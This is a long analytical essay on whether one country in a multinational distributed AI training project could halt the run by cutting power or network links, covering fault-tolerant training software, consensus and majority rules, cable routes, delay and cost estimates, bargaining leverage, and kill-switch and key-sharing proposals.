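Four servers with 2 terabytes of memory each could hold the run's shared state, including the weights and the running average. If every server stores a full copy, the remaining servers can supply it after site D leaves. If each stores only a quarter, D's quarter has to come from a snapshot kept outside D. Without a snapshot, the remaining sites could average their current weights and restart the running average from zero, which would lose some progress but would not end the run.

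Moving D's shard to A in advance would protect against D leaving, but A's departure would then remove two shards. Giving each shard a standby in a second country would be safer. Every learner already receives each updated fragment, so keeping the standby up to date only requires sending the running average as well. The project would also need a fallback for Pathways, the Google software that assigns machines to the learners and shards and directs the data between them.

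### The consensus service and the scheduler

Lockstep systems depend on central services too. In Meta's FT-HSDP, the replicas can't start a step without the consensus service. Salpekar and colleagues compare it to Chubby and Delos, which keep a shared record on several machines. Such services generally keep running as long as more than half of their machines can reach each other.

Suppose the service runs on five machines. If three are at D, D's departure leaves only two, and training stops within a step even though A, B and C still have three-quarters of the replicas. If two are at A and one is at each of the other sites, at least three remain whichever site leaves. The location of a few servers can therefore matter more than the loss of 25,000 AI chips.

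Torchft, the free package for PyTorch, has one central Lighthouse instead. PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* calls it a single point of failure and advises users to run it on a dedicated machine with automatic restarts. Neither measure helps if the whole site has no power, so engineers at A would have to start a new Lighthouse and direct the replicas to it. The guide also warns that changing the list of participants is safe only if at least one replica is on both the old and new lists. The replicas at A, B and C meet that condition.

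The job scheduler finds machines for a replica that has to be rebuilt. If it disappears, the healthy replicas can keep training, but broken ones stay broken. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs becomes one every 24 minutes on 75,000. If these form nine replicas, each fails after 9 × 24 = 216 minutes on average, and the last one fails after about

216 × (1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 611 minutes

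So failures could stop the run in about ten hours. In practice it would last longer, because some failures are software crashes that don't require a new machine. This should be enough time to set up another scheduler, especially if each site already has one for its own machines.

### Data that only one site has

FT-HSDP saves a failed replica's remaining batches for its return. If D leaves for good on day 30 of a 90-day run and nobody reassigns its batches, the unread share of the text is

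1/4 × 60/90 = 1/6

Torchft has a similar weakness. Its data loader divides the text by the largest number of replica groups the operator expects, so if a group remains absent, its portion goes unread. PyTorch's *Data* describes the loader as "inherently lossy".

If the other sites have a copy of D's remaining text, the operator can reassign it to them. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection kept the training text for its Beam model in Google's cloud storage and copied it to the cluster for each run. Every record has a number, and the software can fetch any record directly. An operator with this set-up could give the unread records to A, B and C without searching through the ones D had finished.

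Text is also small enough to store at every site. Beam's pre-training used 23.8 trillion tokens, which take up about 95 terabytes at four bytes per token, not counting the labels stored with them. A link of 400 gigabits per second could carry that in 32 minutes.

Some data may not be allowed to leave D, such as hospital records protected by privacy law or an archive licensed for use in one country. A project can still train on such data at D and send only the weight changes abroad. When D leaves, the model keeps what it has already learned from the data, but A, B and C can't train on the rest of it.

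The other sites can replace D's restricted data with other text, though the model may then be worse at medicine or at D's language. Losing the data would halt the run only if training on it were the run's whole purpose, as with a specialised medical model. If the model is a general one, D can use its data to bargain but cannot halt the run by withdrawing it.

### Reinforcement learning divides the work unevenly

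Sites are most clearly unequal in reinforcement learning, where some chips may only produce attempts at tasks while others update the weights, as in INTELLECT-2. The chips that update the weights, called the trainer, store the full training state and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The other chips, called generators, need only the current weights. In some systems the same chips alternate between the two jobs, but many newer systems separate them.

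Generators are well suited to distant sites. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a design that connects a small, stable group of training GPUs in a data centre to generators over long-distance networks. *AuroraRL* (2026) also keeps the trainer in one place and sends each weight update to one machine per region, which passes it on to its neighbours.

*TensorHub* (2026) reports a test between two data centres with a 9-billion-weight model, 16 training GPUs and eight generating GPUs. The first two generating GPUs waited 2.5 seconds for new weights to arrive over the link between the data centres, and the others copied the weights locally in 0.45 seconds. An operator could therefore easily have the training GPUs in one country and most of the generating GPUs elsewhere.

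Beam's run shows how few chips the trainer needs. At its largest, it had 1,920 training GPUs and 8,576 generating GPUs, so the trainer's share was

1,920 / (1,920 + 8,576) = 18%

With the same division, the four-site project would use about 18,000 chips for the trainer, all of which would fit at D. D's other 7,000 chips and the 75,000 at A, B and C would be generators. If A left, the project would lose 25,000 of its 82,000 generators, or 30%, and training would continue with fewer attempts per hour. If D left, the project would lose its trainer and training would stop.

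### How quickly each role recovers

*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustRL, a system that treats the two roles differently. If a generator produces nothing for 60 seconds, the software checks whether its machine still responds. If it doesn't, other generators take over its unfinished attempts while a new machine starts up. For a model with 32 billion weights, the replacement took 119 seconds, and the failure did not noticeably reduce the generators' total output.

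If the trainer's chips do no calculations for five minutes during the training phase, RobustRL restarts the whole trainer from a checkpoint, which it saves after every step. If the generators run on separate machines from the trainer, they keep working during the restart. To save time, RobustRL can also replace a broken training machine with a generator, but only if both are in the same data centre and have the same hardware.

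Chen and colleagues tested the system on 128 GPUs by killing all the trainer's programs once every ten steps. They compared it with a version of ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery system, that also restarted the generators.

| Task | Weights in the model | Time saved by restarting only the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 billion | 0.8 to 2.1 hours |
| Mathematics | 32 billion | 1.4 to 1.6 hours |
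| Software repairs | 32 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 hours |

Restarts took less than 5% of total time with RobustRL, compared with about 20% with ByteRobust. RobustRL saved the most time on software repairs, because attempts at these take longest and a full restart throws away unfinished attempts.

The test shows that a trainer can restart without disturbing the generators, but it only killed programs and didn't remove a data centre. If D has the whole trainer and leaves, A, B and C have to build a new one, and no generator at D can step in. Their own generators can't work ahead for long, because AuroraRL allows them to be only one version of the weights behind the trainer, and Beam's software accepts fewer new attempts when the trainer falls behind.

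Larger and newer systems have the same weak point. Beam's software replaced broken generators while the run continued, but a failure of the trainer or the control service that manages the job forced a restart from a checkpoint. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a crashed generator program up to 42 times faster than a cold start, but it still restores a failed trainer from the latest checkpoint and doesn't cover failures of the control software. In RobustRL, losing one of the management programs also restarts the entire job.

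A, B and C should still be able to resume if they have a recent checkpoint. They would turn about 14,000 of their generators into a new trainer, which keeps the same balance between training and generation. Reflection changed the size of Beam's trainer several times during the run without losing any training state, so a smaller trainer should work. Beam's checkpoints in this phase were 14.5 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in about five minutes.

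Even without a checkpoint, the remaining sites would have the current weights, because their generators use them. Their copies may be less exact, and the new trainer would have to rebuild the running averages, but missing a quarter of the layers would be much worse. D can force a pause by leaving with the trainer, but that alone would not give it a veto.

Losing a smaller component can also stop the learning. In Beam's run, a separate AI model, the judge, reviewed attempts that had passed the automatic tests. In the strictest setting, an attempt counted as failed if the judge was still unavailable after several tries. If D hosted the only judge, A, B and C could keep producing attempts, but none that needed the judge's approval would earn a reward. The judge's weights stay fixed throughout the run, so every site could keep a copy.

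### Credentials, code and staff

Programs in different data centres use digital credentials, which often expire and need renewal, to prove that they may read files or start jobs. Beam's run once crashed because its credentials expired, and Reflection had to change the software to keep retrying the renewal. If D ran the only service that issued credentials, the other sites might not be affected by its withdrawal until their credentials expired.

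The other countries control their own machines, so their administrators can set up a new service and issue new credentials. They can't replace a decryption key in the same way, because a new key won't open files encrypted for the old one.

The source code is easy to copy but just as necessary. Reflection froze a version of the code before the run and prepared a software package for every relaunch. If only site D had copies, sites A, B and C might have the weights but no program that could continue training them. They could write one, but small differences from the original's calculations might take weeks to find. Keeping a copy of the code and the package in each country avoids this.

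Finally, the remaining sites need people who know how to run the system. Reflection kept two people on call around the clock in 24-hour shifts and recorded each failure and its solution in a shared logbook. In the reinforcement-learning phase, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without help, and people had to handle some of the others. If all the specialists were D's employees, the first restart could take much longer. Mixed teams and practice restarts without D would help, and they cost little compared with the chips.

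Most of these functions need few chips or none, so a project can keep copies in at least two countries. The table assumes instead that D has the only working copy.

| Function | What happens when D leaves | How to duplicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator shard | merging stops, and the sites train separately | a standby shard in another country |
| Consensus service | lockstep training stops within a step | no country has half or more of its machines |
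| Job scheduler | training continues, but broken replicas stay out | a scheduler at each site |
| Text that others may copy | D's share goes unread | all the text at every site |
| Text that must stay in D | the model learns nothing more from it | impossible; use similar text from elsewhere |
| Generators | fewer attempts per hour | already spread over the sites |
| Trainer | weight updates stop, and generators soon run idle | checkpoints abroad and a plan for a new trainer |
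| Control software for reinforcement learning | the job has to restart | a standby and saved job records abroad |
| Judge model | attempts that need its approval earn no reward | a copy at every site |
| Credential service | jobs fail when their credentials expire | a second service in another country |
| Source code | running programs continue, but a relaunch may be impossible | the code and software package in each country |
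| Specialist staff | repairs and restarts take longer | mixed teams and a shared logbook |

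## Is cutting the network links different from cutting the power?

If D's government cuts the network links instead of the power, D's chips keep running with everything they had in memory. A, B and C lose the same 25,000 chips either way. But after a network cut, D may be able to continue training alone, which would split the run into two.

A power cut erases the memory of D's chips and leaves only the files on its drives. What D still has after a network cut depends on the layout:

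| Layout | D after a power cut | D after a network cut |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, complete copy at each site | could restart later from its drives | stops at the next exchange, but could restart alone from the newest weights |
| Loosely synchronised | could restart later from its drives | keeps training alone without a pause |
| Model divided by layers | has layers 61 to 80 on its drives, if it saved them | has layers 61 to 80 in memory, but cannot train without the others |

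A government that considers the model dangerous would gain little by cutting only the network links, because its own site might keep training the model where its partners can't see it. The government would also have to stop the training program. A government that wants its own model would prefer to cut only the links.

The software at A, B and C can't distinguish cut network links from a power cut at D, because in both cases messages from D stop arriving. It has to respond without information about whether D is still training.

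### Identical copies or continued work

Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for databases with copies in several places. The best-known result is the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define its three properties roughly as follows:

- **Consistency:** the service answers every request as if there were only one central copy of the data.
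- **Availability:** every request eventually gets an answer.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps its promises even if the network splits into groups that can't reach each other.

The theorem states that no service can guarantee all three. Suppose servers at A and D both store the number 5, and the link between them fails. A customer asks the server at D to change the number to 6, and another customer then asks the server at A for the current number. The server at A has received no message from D, so it can't tell whether the number has changed. It can answer 5, which is wrong, or wait for a message from D, which may never arrive. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that a system that behaves as if there were only one copy of the data may have to delay its work until the servers can communicate again.

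*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* applies the idea to training. Consistency means that every chip works with the same synchronised weights, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when connections are slow or unstable. Lockstep training gives up availability and partition tolerance for consistency. Google's design gives up consistency instead. Its learners never wait for each other, so their weights differ slightly.

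The theorem applies to training only by analogy, because it is about services that must give the one correct answer. A site that trains on slightly outdated weights still produces useful changes, so giving up consistency does much less harm in training than in a bank's database. Lockstep training is also less rigid than the analogy implies. Meta's system keeps the copies identical but drops a missing site after a minute and continues without it.

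Gilbert and Lynch point out that a service can also require stricter consistency for some parts than for others. An online shop may show a slightly outdated stock list but keep its bills exact. Similarly, a training project could let the weights differ between sites and still require strict agreement on which sites belong to the run.

### Who continues after a split?

The usual way to reach such agreement is a majority rule, under which a group may continue only if it contains more than half of all members. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, so at most one continues. *Failure modes*, part of the manual for etcd, a program that keeps a shared record on several machines, says that after a network split the majority side stays available and the minority side stops. When the link returns, the minority side recognises the majority's leader and recovers its state.

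With one vote per site, a majority is three of four. If D cuts itself off, A, B and C continue and D has to stop. But if the network splits into two pairs, neither pair has three votes, and all four sites stop.

The manual recommends an odd number of members. etcd needs two votes out of three and three out of four, so the fourth member doesn't allow the system to survive any more losses than three would. The project could add a fifth vote on a small server in country E, which has no AI chips:

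| Groups after the split | Four votes, three needed | Five votes, three needed | No majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D alone | A, B and C continue | A, B and C continue | two runs are possible |
| A, B and C, D | nobody continues | the pair that can reach E continues | two runs are possible |
| every site alone | nobody continues | nobody continues | four runs are possible |

Google's usual setting has no such rule, because the coordinator merges results as soon as one learner has reported. If the coordinator is at A and the network splits into pairs, A and B keep exchanging results while C and D each train alone. If C and D have a recent copy of the coordinator's state, they can start their own coordinator. The project then has two runs with the same history, each with half the chips.

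Torchft, a free package for PyTorch, can split in a similar way. PyTorch warns that two quorums can form if replicas connect to different Lighthouses, because each Lighthouse counts only the healthy replicas connected to it. D's replica could then form a quorum by itself. To prevent this, the guide recommends setting the minimum number of replicas to at least a majority, which would be three in a project with one replica per site.

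Such a rule prevents accidental splits, but it can't stop a government that wants one, because D's engineers control the machines at D and can start a new Lighthouse with a minimum of one. A and B could also override the rule after a split into pairs, so the run would be paused until their engineers agreed to do so.

### Putting two runs back together

Reuniting two halves of a split system can take far longer than the split lasted. In 2018, the software platform GitHub lost the connection between its US East Coast hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. InfoQ (2018) reports that the East Coast data centre accepted changes in that time that had not reached the West Coast, while software automatically redirected new changes to the West Coast. Each side then had data the other lacked. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the service was degraded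 for 24 hours and 11 minutes, and staff had to reconcile some of the changes by hand.

GitHub had to preserve its users' changes on both sides, whereas a training project can discard one side's work. In 43 seconds, D would complete about two 20-second steps. Under Google's design, the updates D missed would overwrite its own weights when it reconnected.

Keeping the work of both sides would be harder after a long split. The original DiLoCo worked with 1,000 steps between exchanges, but two groups that train apart for a month complete about 130,000. Their models may have become so different that averaging the weights ruins both. The partners would probably have to choose one of the two runs, and by then each side might have a reason to prefer its own.

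### How complete does the cut have to be?

A site may have several connections to the outside world, and a loosely synchronised run can make do with a very weak one. Google simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. The figures are in gigabits per second:

| Share of time the chips spend computing | Lockstep | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number |
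|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 391 | 3.8 | 0.94 |

At 95%, the looser method with 4-bit numbers needs less than 1/200 of the bandwidth. Most of the saving comes from sending only one of 24 fragments per step and allowing two steps for the exchange. Using 4-bit numbers cuts the bandwidth by another factor of four. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights and many simulated failures, 4-bit numbers raised the loss by only 0.09%. With 2-bit numbers, the loss rose by 32%, so this simple kind of rounding can save little more bandwidth.

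The four-site project would have a much larger model but also longer steps. In the simulation, the required bandwidth is proportional to the number of weights and inversely proportional to the time per step. It also depends on the number of sites, n, through the factor 2(n − 1)/n, which is 1.75 for eight sites and 1.5 for four. For a trillion weights and 20-second steps, this gives

Decoupled DiLoCo: 0.84 × 200 / 20 × 1.5 / 1.75 = 7.2 gigabits per second

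lockstep: 198 × 200 / 20 × 1.5 / 1.75 = 1,700 gigabits per second

This estimate is rough because the model is 200 times larger than the simulated one, but Epoch AI considers low-bandwidth training technically feasible at the scale of frontier models.

Google's run with 12 billion weights tested the method over real long-distance links, whose bandwidth Douillard puts at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Three of its eight learners were in the western United States, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Steps took about as long as they did with all eight learners in one place, because each exchange finished within a single step of computing. Lockstep training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Google's paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large lockstep run would reserve more bandwidth. But the comparison roughly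 fits a site whose main cables have just been cut, because that site has only the remaining bandwidth to use.

A backup route that is far too slow for lockstep training may therefore be enough for a loosely synchronised run. To isolate D from such a run, its government would have to cut or block almost every connection with a capacity of several gigabits per second. If less bandwidth were available, the sites could exchange results less often. They might fly hard drives between countries once a day, since a trillion weights take up only 4 terabytes. But that would mean 4,320 steps between exchanges, over four times the 1,000 at which the original DiLoCo still worked well.

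In lockstep training, a partial cut can do more damage than a complete one. If D stops communicating, Meta's software drops it after 60 seconds. If D instead slows its link so that every exchange takes 50 seconds, the timeout never expires, and each step takes about 70 seconds instead of 20. This would slow all four sites until the operators removed D by hand.

### A country that has the cables but no chips

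Suppose every cable linking A and B to C and D runs through country E. If E's government cuts them, all 100,000 chips still have power, but each pair has only two of the four votes. Neither has a majority, so the whole run stops. E could therefore pause the run, even though D's withdrawal of a quarter of the chips would only slow it. A fifth vote would help only if its server were outside E. Otherwise, the government could isolate it too, and neither pair would reach three of five votes.

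To get around E, the project needs a route that avoids E's territory. A second cable from a different company doesn't help if it also comes ashore in E. The route needs enough spare capacity, the project needs the right to use it, and the equipment at both ends has to be ready to switch over. The extra distance is a minor problem. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in fibre, so a detour of 10,000 kilometres adds about a twentieth of a second each way. Google's design allows two training steps for an exchange.

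Finding 7 gigabits per second at short notice seems realistic. Lockstep training would need 1,700 gigabits per second, which is less than 1% of the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. But the project might struggle to rent that much while other customers of the severed cables were also looking for replacements.

Recent cable faults show how much depends on having another route. A fault between the two Congos interrupted the West Africa Cable System for 18 days, from 29 October to 16 November, but Congo Telecom stayed connected through backup routes (Telecompaper, *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruption*). When faults hit Philippine links to Singapore and Hong Kong in October 2026, the operator PLDT rerouted most of the affected traffic (Status Is Down, *Philippine submarine-cable outage slows internet; PLDT reroutes most affected traffic*, 2026). Providers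 still warned customers of slow or intermittent service. Pakistan's internet also slowed significantly after cable faults in November 2026 (Combs, *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says*, 2026).

Syria fared worse, with severe disruption across the country, when a cable to Egypt was damaged in what its state telecom operator called sabotage (Telecompaper, *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*). These reports cover ordinary internet users and don't include how much bandwidth remained, so we can't tell from them whether a training run would have survived. But 18 days is a fifth of a 90-day run, and if E cut the cables on purpose, it could also refuse to let anyone repair them.

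E might also carry only some of the cables, such as those between A and C. If those were cut, B could still reach both sites, but A and C could not reach each other directly. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning* examines failures of this kind in existing systems and reports silent data loss and corruption. Every failure in the study could occur after a single machine lost only some of its connections. One reason is that the machines have conflicting information about which of them are still available. Google's learners are less exposed because they normally communicate only with the coordinator. If the coordinator is at B, losing the link between A and C hardly matters. In a lockstep run, B could forward the traffic between A and C if its own links had enough capacity.

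Satellites are another possible route, and Hilotin's *Starlink vs submarine cables* describes them as a vital backup when cables break. A satellite link might be too slow for the weights, but votes and step counts require very little data. Even if the two pairs could not train together, they could still agree on which pair should continue the run.

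## If the run continues, how much does the departure cost it?

If the run continues after D leaves, it takes longer, trains on less text or needs replacement chips from elsewhere. The size of the setback depends mainly on D's share of the computing and how much of the run is left.

### The delay

Suppose a site that supplies a share s of the computing leaves with R days to go. The others work at 1 − s of the old speed, so they need R/(1 − s) days for what would have taken R. The difference, plus the initial stall, is the delay:

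delay = stall + R/(1 − s) − R = stall + R × s/(1 − s)

If D supplies a quarter of the computing power and leaves with 100 days to go, the slowdown adds 100 × 0.25/0.75 ≈ 33 days. The stall adds minutes if the software drops D automatically, and hours or days if engineers have to restart the run by hand.

A real project might be less evenly divided, as in Forethought's proposal, which puts half of the data centres in the United States. Suppose one large member has 50,000 of the project's 100,000 chips and eight small members have 6,250 each. Without the stall, the delays in days are

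| Who leaves | Share | 100 days left | 50 days left | 10 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one small member | 6.25% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| two small members | 12.5% | 14.3 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| four small members | 25% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| seven small members | 43.75% | 77.8 | 38.9 | 7.8 |
| all eight, or the large member | 50% | 100 | 50 | 10 |

A small member's exit adds one fifteenth to the remaining training time. If fewer than 15 days remain, a restart that takes a full day would delay the run more than the loss of the chips would.

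### How accurate is the formula?

The formula assumes that training speed is proportional to computing power, that nobody replaces the lost chips, and that the run still processes all its training text.

The share s measures computing, which can differ from the share of chips. If D's 25,000 chips were twice as fast as the others, D would supply 40% of the computing, and its exit would delay the run by 67 days instead of 33.

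Google's tests with extra learners that came and went provide a check on the assumption about speed. The extra computing was available for half of the work, so if speed is proportional to computing, a run with x times extra should take 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(1 + x) of the normal time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports these times:

| Extra computing | Predicted time | Loosely synchronised | Lockstep |
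|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 90% | 107% |
| 50% | 83% | 83% | 109% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 102% |
| 300% | 63% | 62% | 80% |

The prediction is almost exact for loosely synchronised training but fails for lockstep training, where new chips first had to copy the model and then exchange gradients over long links with no reserved capacity. A lockstep run slowed by its link to D might therefore lose less than the formula predicts when D leaves, because each step would take less time.

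The number of sites may also affect the delay. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that spreading a run over eight sites instead of one is as wasteful as cutting its computing by a factor of 1.5. If the waste grows steadily with the number of sites, three sites use their chips about 6% better than four, and D's exit delays the run by 26 days instead of 33. But the waste seems to shrink as models grow. In Google's tests, eight learners matched lockstep training on models of up to 9 billion weights, so for a trillion-weight model I expect the uncorrected figure of 33 days to be closer.

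In lockstep training, D's exit also shrinks the batch. If each site processes 2 million tokens per step, the batch falls from 8 million to 6 million. The formula assumes that the model learns as much from each token as before, which is true as long as the old batch was below the critical batch size. Above that size, adding more tokens to each step does little to improve the gradient estimate.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this limit on models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They restarted training from saved copies with different batch sizes, trained each version on 2 billion tokens and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens).

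*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from other experiments:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

At 8 million tokens every 20 seconds, a 100-day run processes 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives a batch-size limit of 18 million tokens. Both estimates are far above 8 million, so the smaller batch should do no harm. If the old batch had been above the limit, the smaller one would use the text more efficiently, and the delay would be shorter than the formula predicts.

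The operator may have to adjust the learning rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best rate grew in proportion to the batch size raised to the power of 0.56. For D's exit, that means lowering the rate by 15%, close to the 13% from Meta's square-root rule. In loosely synchronised training, each remaining site keeps its own batch of 2 million tokens.

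### Finishing on time with less text

Partners with a deadline could finish on the planned day and leave some text unread:

unread share of the text = s × days left / planned length of the run

A 100-day run trains on a quarter less text than planned if the large member leaves halfway through, and 0.6% less if a small member leaves with 10 days to go.

To compare this loss with a delay, one can ask how far each option puts the model behind the frontier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives yearly growth rates of 1.37 times for computing per dollar, 3 times for the efficiency of training methods and 3.5 times for spending. Multiplied together, they make the effective computing behind the best models grow about 14-fold a year. If the large member leaves on the first day, finishing on time halves the computing, which sets the model back by

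log 2 / log 14.4 = 0.26 years, or 95 days

Waiting would delay the run by 100 days. If a small member leaves, the figures are 9 days and 7 days. The partners lose about the same either way.

Rahman calculates that, at these growth rates, a shorter run that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake a run longer than about 4.5 months. A 100-day run that stretches to 107 days stays well within that limit, but one that stretches to 200 days exceeds it. If a treaty slowed AI progress everywhere, the limit would be about two years, and a delay would set the partners back much less.

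### Replacing the lost chips

The partners can also rent chips. If replacements with the same computing power arrive after w days, the run loses only the work D would have done in that time:

delay = stall + s × w

With a wait of 30 days, D's exit costs 7.5 days, a small member's about 2 and the large member's 15.

Renting need not cost more than waiting. If A, B and C work 33 days longer, their 75,000 chips supply 2.5 million extra chip-days, exactly what D would have supplied in 100 days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. At these two prices, 25,000 H100s for 100 days cost

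25,000 × 24 × 100 × $2.74 = $164 million

25,000 × 24 × 100 × $3.53 = $212 million

In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count, so D's share of the project's chips is less than 0.2% of the world total. Chips have also become easier to get recently. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A shortage could return before a project needs the chips.

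Who owns the chips may matter more than how many there are. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If a small member leaves a project that includes the United States, its partners can probably find replacement chips. If the United States leaves, it could press those companies not to rent chips to the remaining members.

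Rented chips are also more useful in a loosely synchronised run, as Google's test with extra learners showed. But a project that wants to keep its weights secret can rent only from providers it trusts.

### What a threat to leave is worth

A member without a veto can threaten its partners only with the loss of its own contribution. In the nine-country project, replacing a small member's 6,250 chips for 100 days would cost about $41 million at the lower price. If the partners can find the chips in time, they have little reason to concede more than that to keep the member. If it left, they would also no longer have to share the model's benefits with it.

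A member has more leverage if it holds something the others can't quickly buy elsewhere, such as restricted medical data or the only chips of a new generation. Spare electricity is also valuable, but mostly for the next run, because the current one already has its power supply.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing. The delay formula supports this for large shares. A country with 6% can delay the run by a week, but eight such countries together can double its remaining length.

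Small members can therefore delay training much more by leaving together. If eight members each left a different project, they would add 8 × 6.7 = 53 days in total, but if all eight left the same project, they would add 100. Each departure from the same project adds more days than the one before, from 6.7 for the first to 22 for the eighth, because it removes a larger share of what is left.

For the same reason, the large member has a strong incentive to break up the group. If it persuades one of the eight to stay, perhaps by offering better access to the finished model, the threatened delay falls from 100 days to 78. The small members would need to trust each other or have a binding agreement.

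If they stay together and have the training state, they can also continue the run themselves. Each side would then have 50,000 chips and need 200 days to finish the remaining work, so neither could claim to need the other less.

This leverage shrinks as the run progresses. A government may not become worried until the model starts to show dangerous abilities, which could be near the end. With 10 days to go, a small member can delay the run by only 16 hours. It could still threaten to stay out of the next run, which would give it more leverage because its absence would slow that run from start to finish.

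### Can governments still stop distributed training?

D's government already knows about the run and wants to stop it against its partners' wishes. Most analysts who discuss distributed training address a different problem, which is whether governments can find and regulate a run.

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could erode "shutdownability", the ability to switch off a dangerous model. They are mainly concerned about leaderless peer-to-peer networks, and in 2025 they knew of no training system that had fully become one. But D can lose its power to stop training long before then, because fault-tolerant software also lets a centrally managed run continue against one member's wishes.

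The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the worry was overstated, because only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for frontier models, even across several sites. That still seems right for frontier runs, since loose synchronisation doesn't reduce the number of chips they need. Transformer also argued that governments would notice the construction of huge fibre links. That argument is weaker now, because a loosely synchronised run may need only a few gigabits per second, which existing cables can carry.

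*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic and suggests that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. It cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. That argument goes too far for today's frontier, where a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that the largest runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. Compute for the internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

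Rahman concludes that distributed runs could exceed every existing or proposed regulatory threshold for training, and that current technical countermeasures are insufficient. But chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections could together make it possible to monitor such runs again. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends acting early, because governments may not notice when they lose the ability to restrain AI development.

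Legal authority over the operator can be more powerful than control of a site. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order concerned finished models, but a government with authority over the company that manages a training run might be able to stop the run at every site, including sites abroad.

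### What leaving costs the country that leaves

D keeps its chips and can rent them out for about $1.6 million a day at the lower price, or use them for its own projects. Continuing the run alone is less attractive because, with 100 days of work left, D would need 400 days to finish and a small member of the nine-country project would need 1,600. By Rahman's estimate, newer runs would overtake both long before they finished.

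D may also lose access to the finished model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a small group increasingly decides, on national security grounds, who may use frontier models and on what terms. A country that has just left the project is unlikely to get generous terms from its former partners.

Whether the delay justifies withdrawing depends on the government's goal. A week's delay could be enough if a partner's parliament is about to vote on the project. A joint exit that adds 100 days might leave time to negotiate a treaty or finish a long safety study, though the remaining partners would keep training in the meantime.

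A government that wants to prevent the model from being built does not achieve that by delaying it for days or months. By leaving, it also gives up its say in how the partners test the model and its right to see the results. A small member might do more for safety by staying and insisting on better tests than by delaying the model by a week.

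## Can a veto be built in on purpose, and what would it cost?

With fault-tolerant software, A, B and C continue the run without D by default. If every member is to have the power to halt the run, the project must build it in, and Forethought's proposal contains two measures that might do so.

Forethought wants an international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, and two thirds of the members would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States would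 have half of the computing power and might take full control of the data centres once the project had built AGI, and both measures guard against this.

### A switch for every site, or only for one's own?

Every government can already close the data centres in its own country, but if all eight smaller members did so, the United States could still finish the run with its half of the chips. The kill switches therefore serve their purpose only if the leader of Japan or New Zealand can switch off data centres in America.

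Forethought leaves open whether one leader could do this alone or several would have to act together. Each of the nine members has a veto only in the first case. The draft treaty attached to the proposal has no clause on switches or keys, so it doesn't settle the question.

A switch that one leader can use alone would fit badly with the proposed voting rules. The United States would get 52% of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes, but stopping a training run is not on the treaty's list of major decisions. The United States alone could therefore vote to continue a run, and New Zealand could then switch it off.

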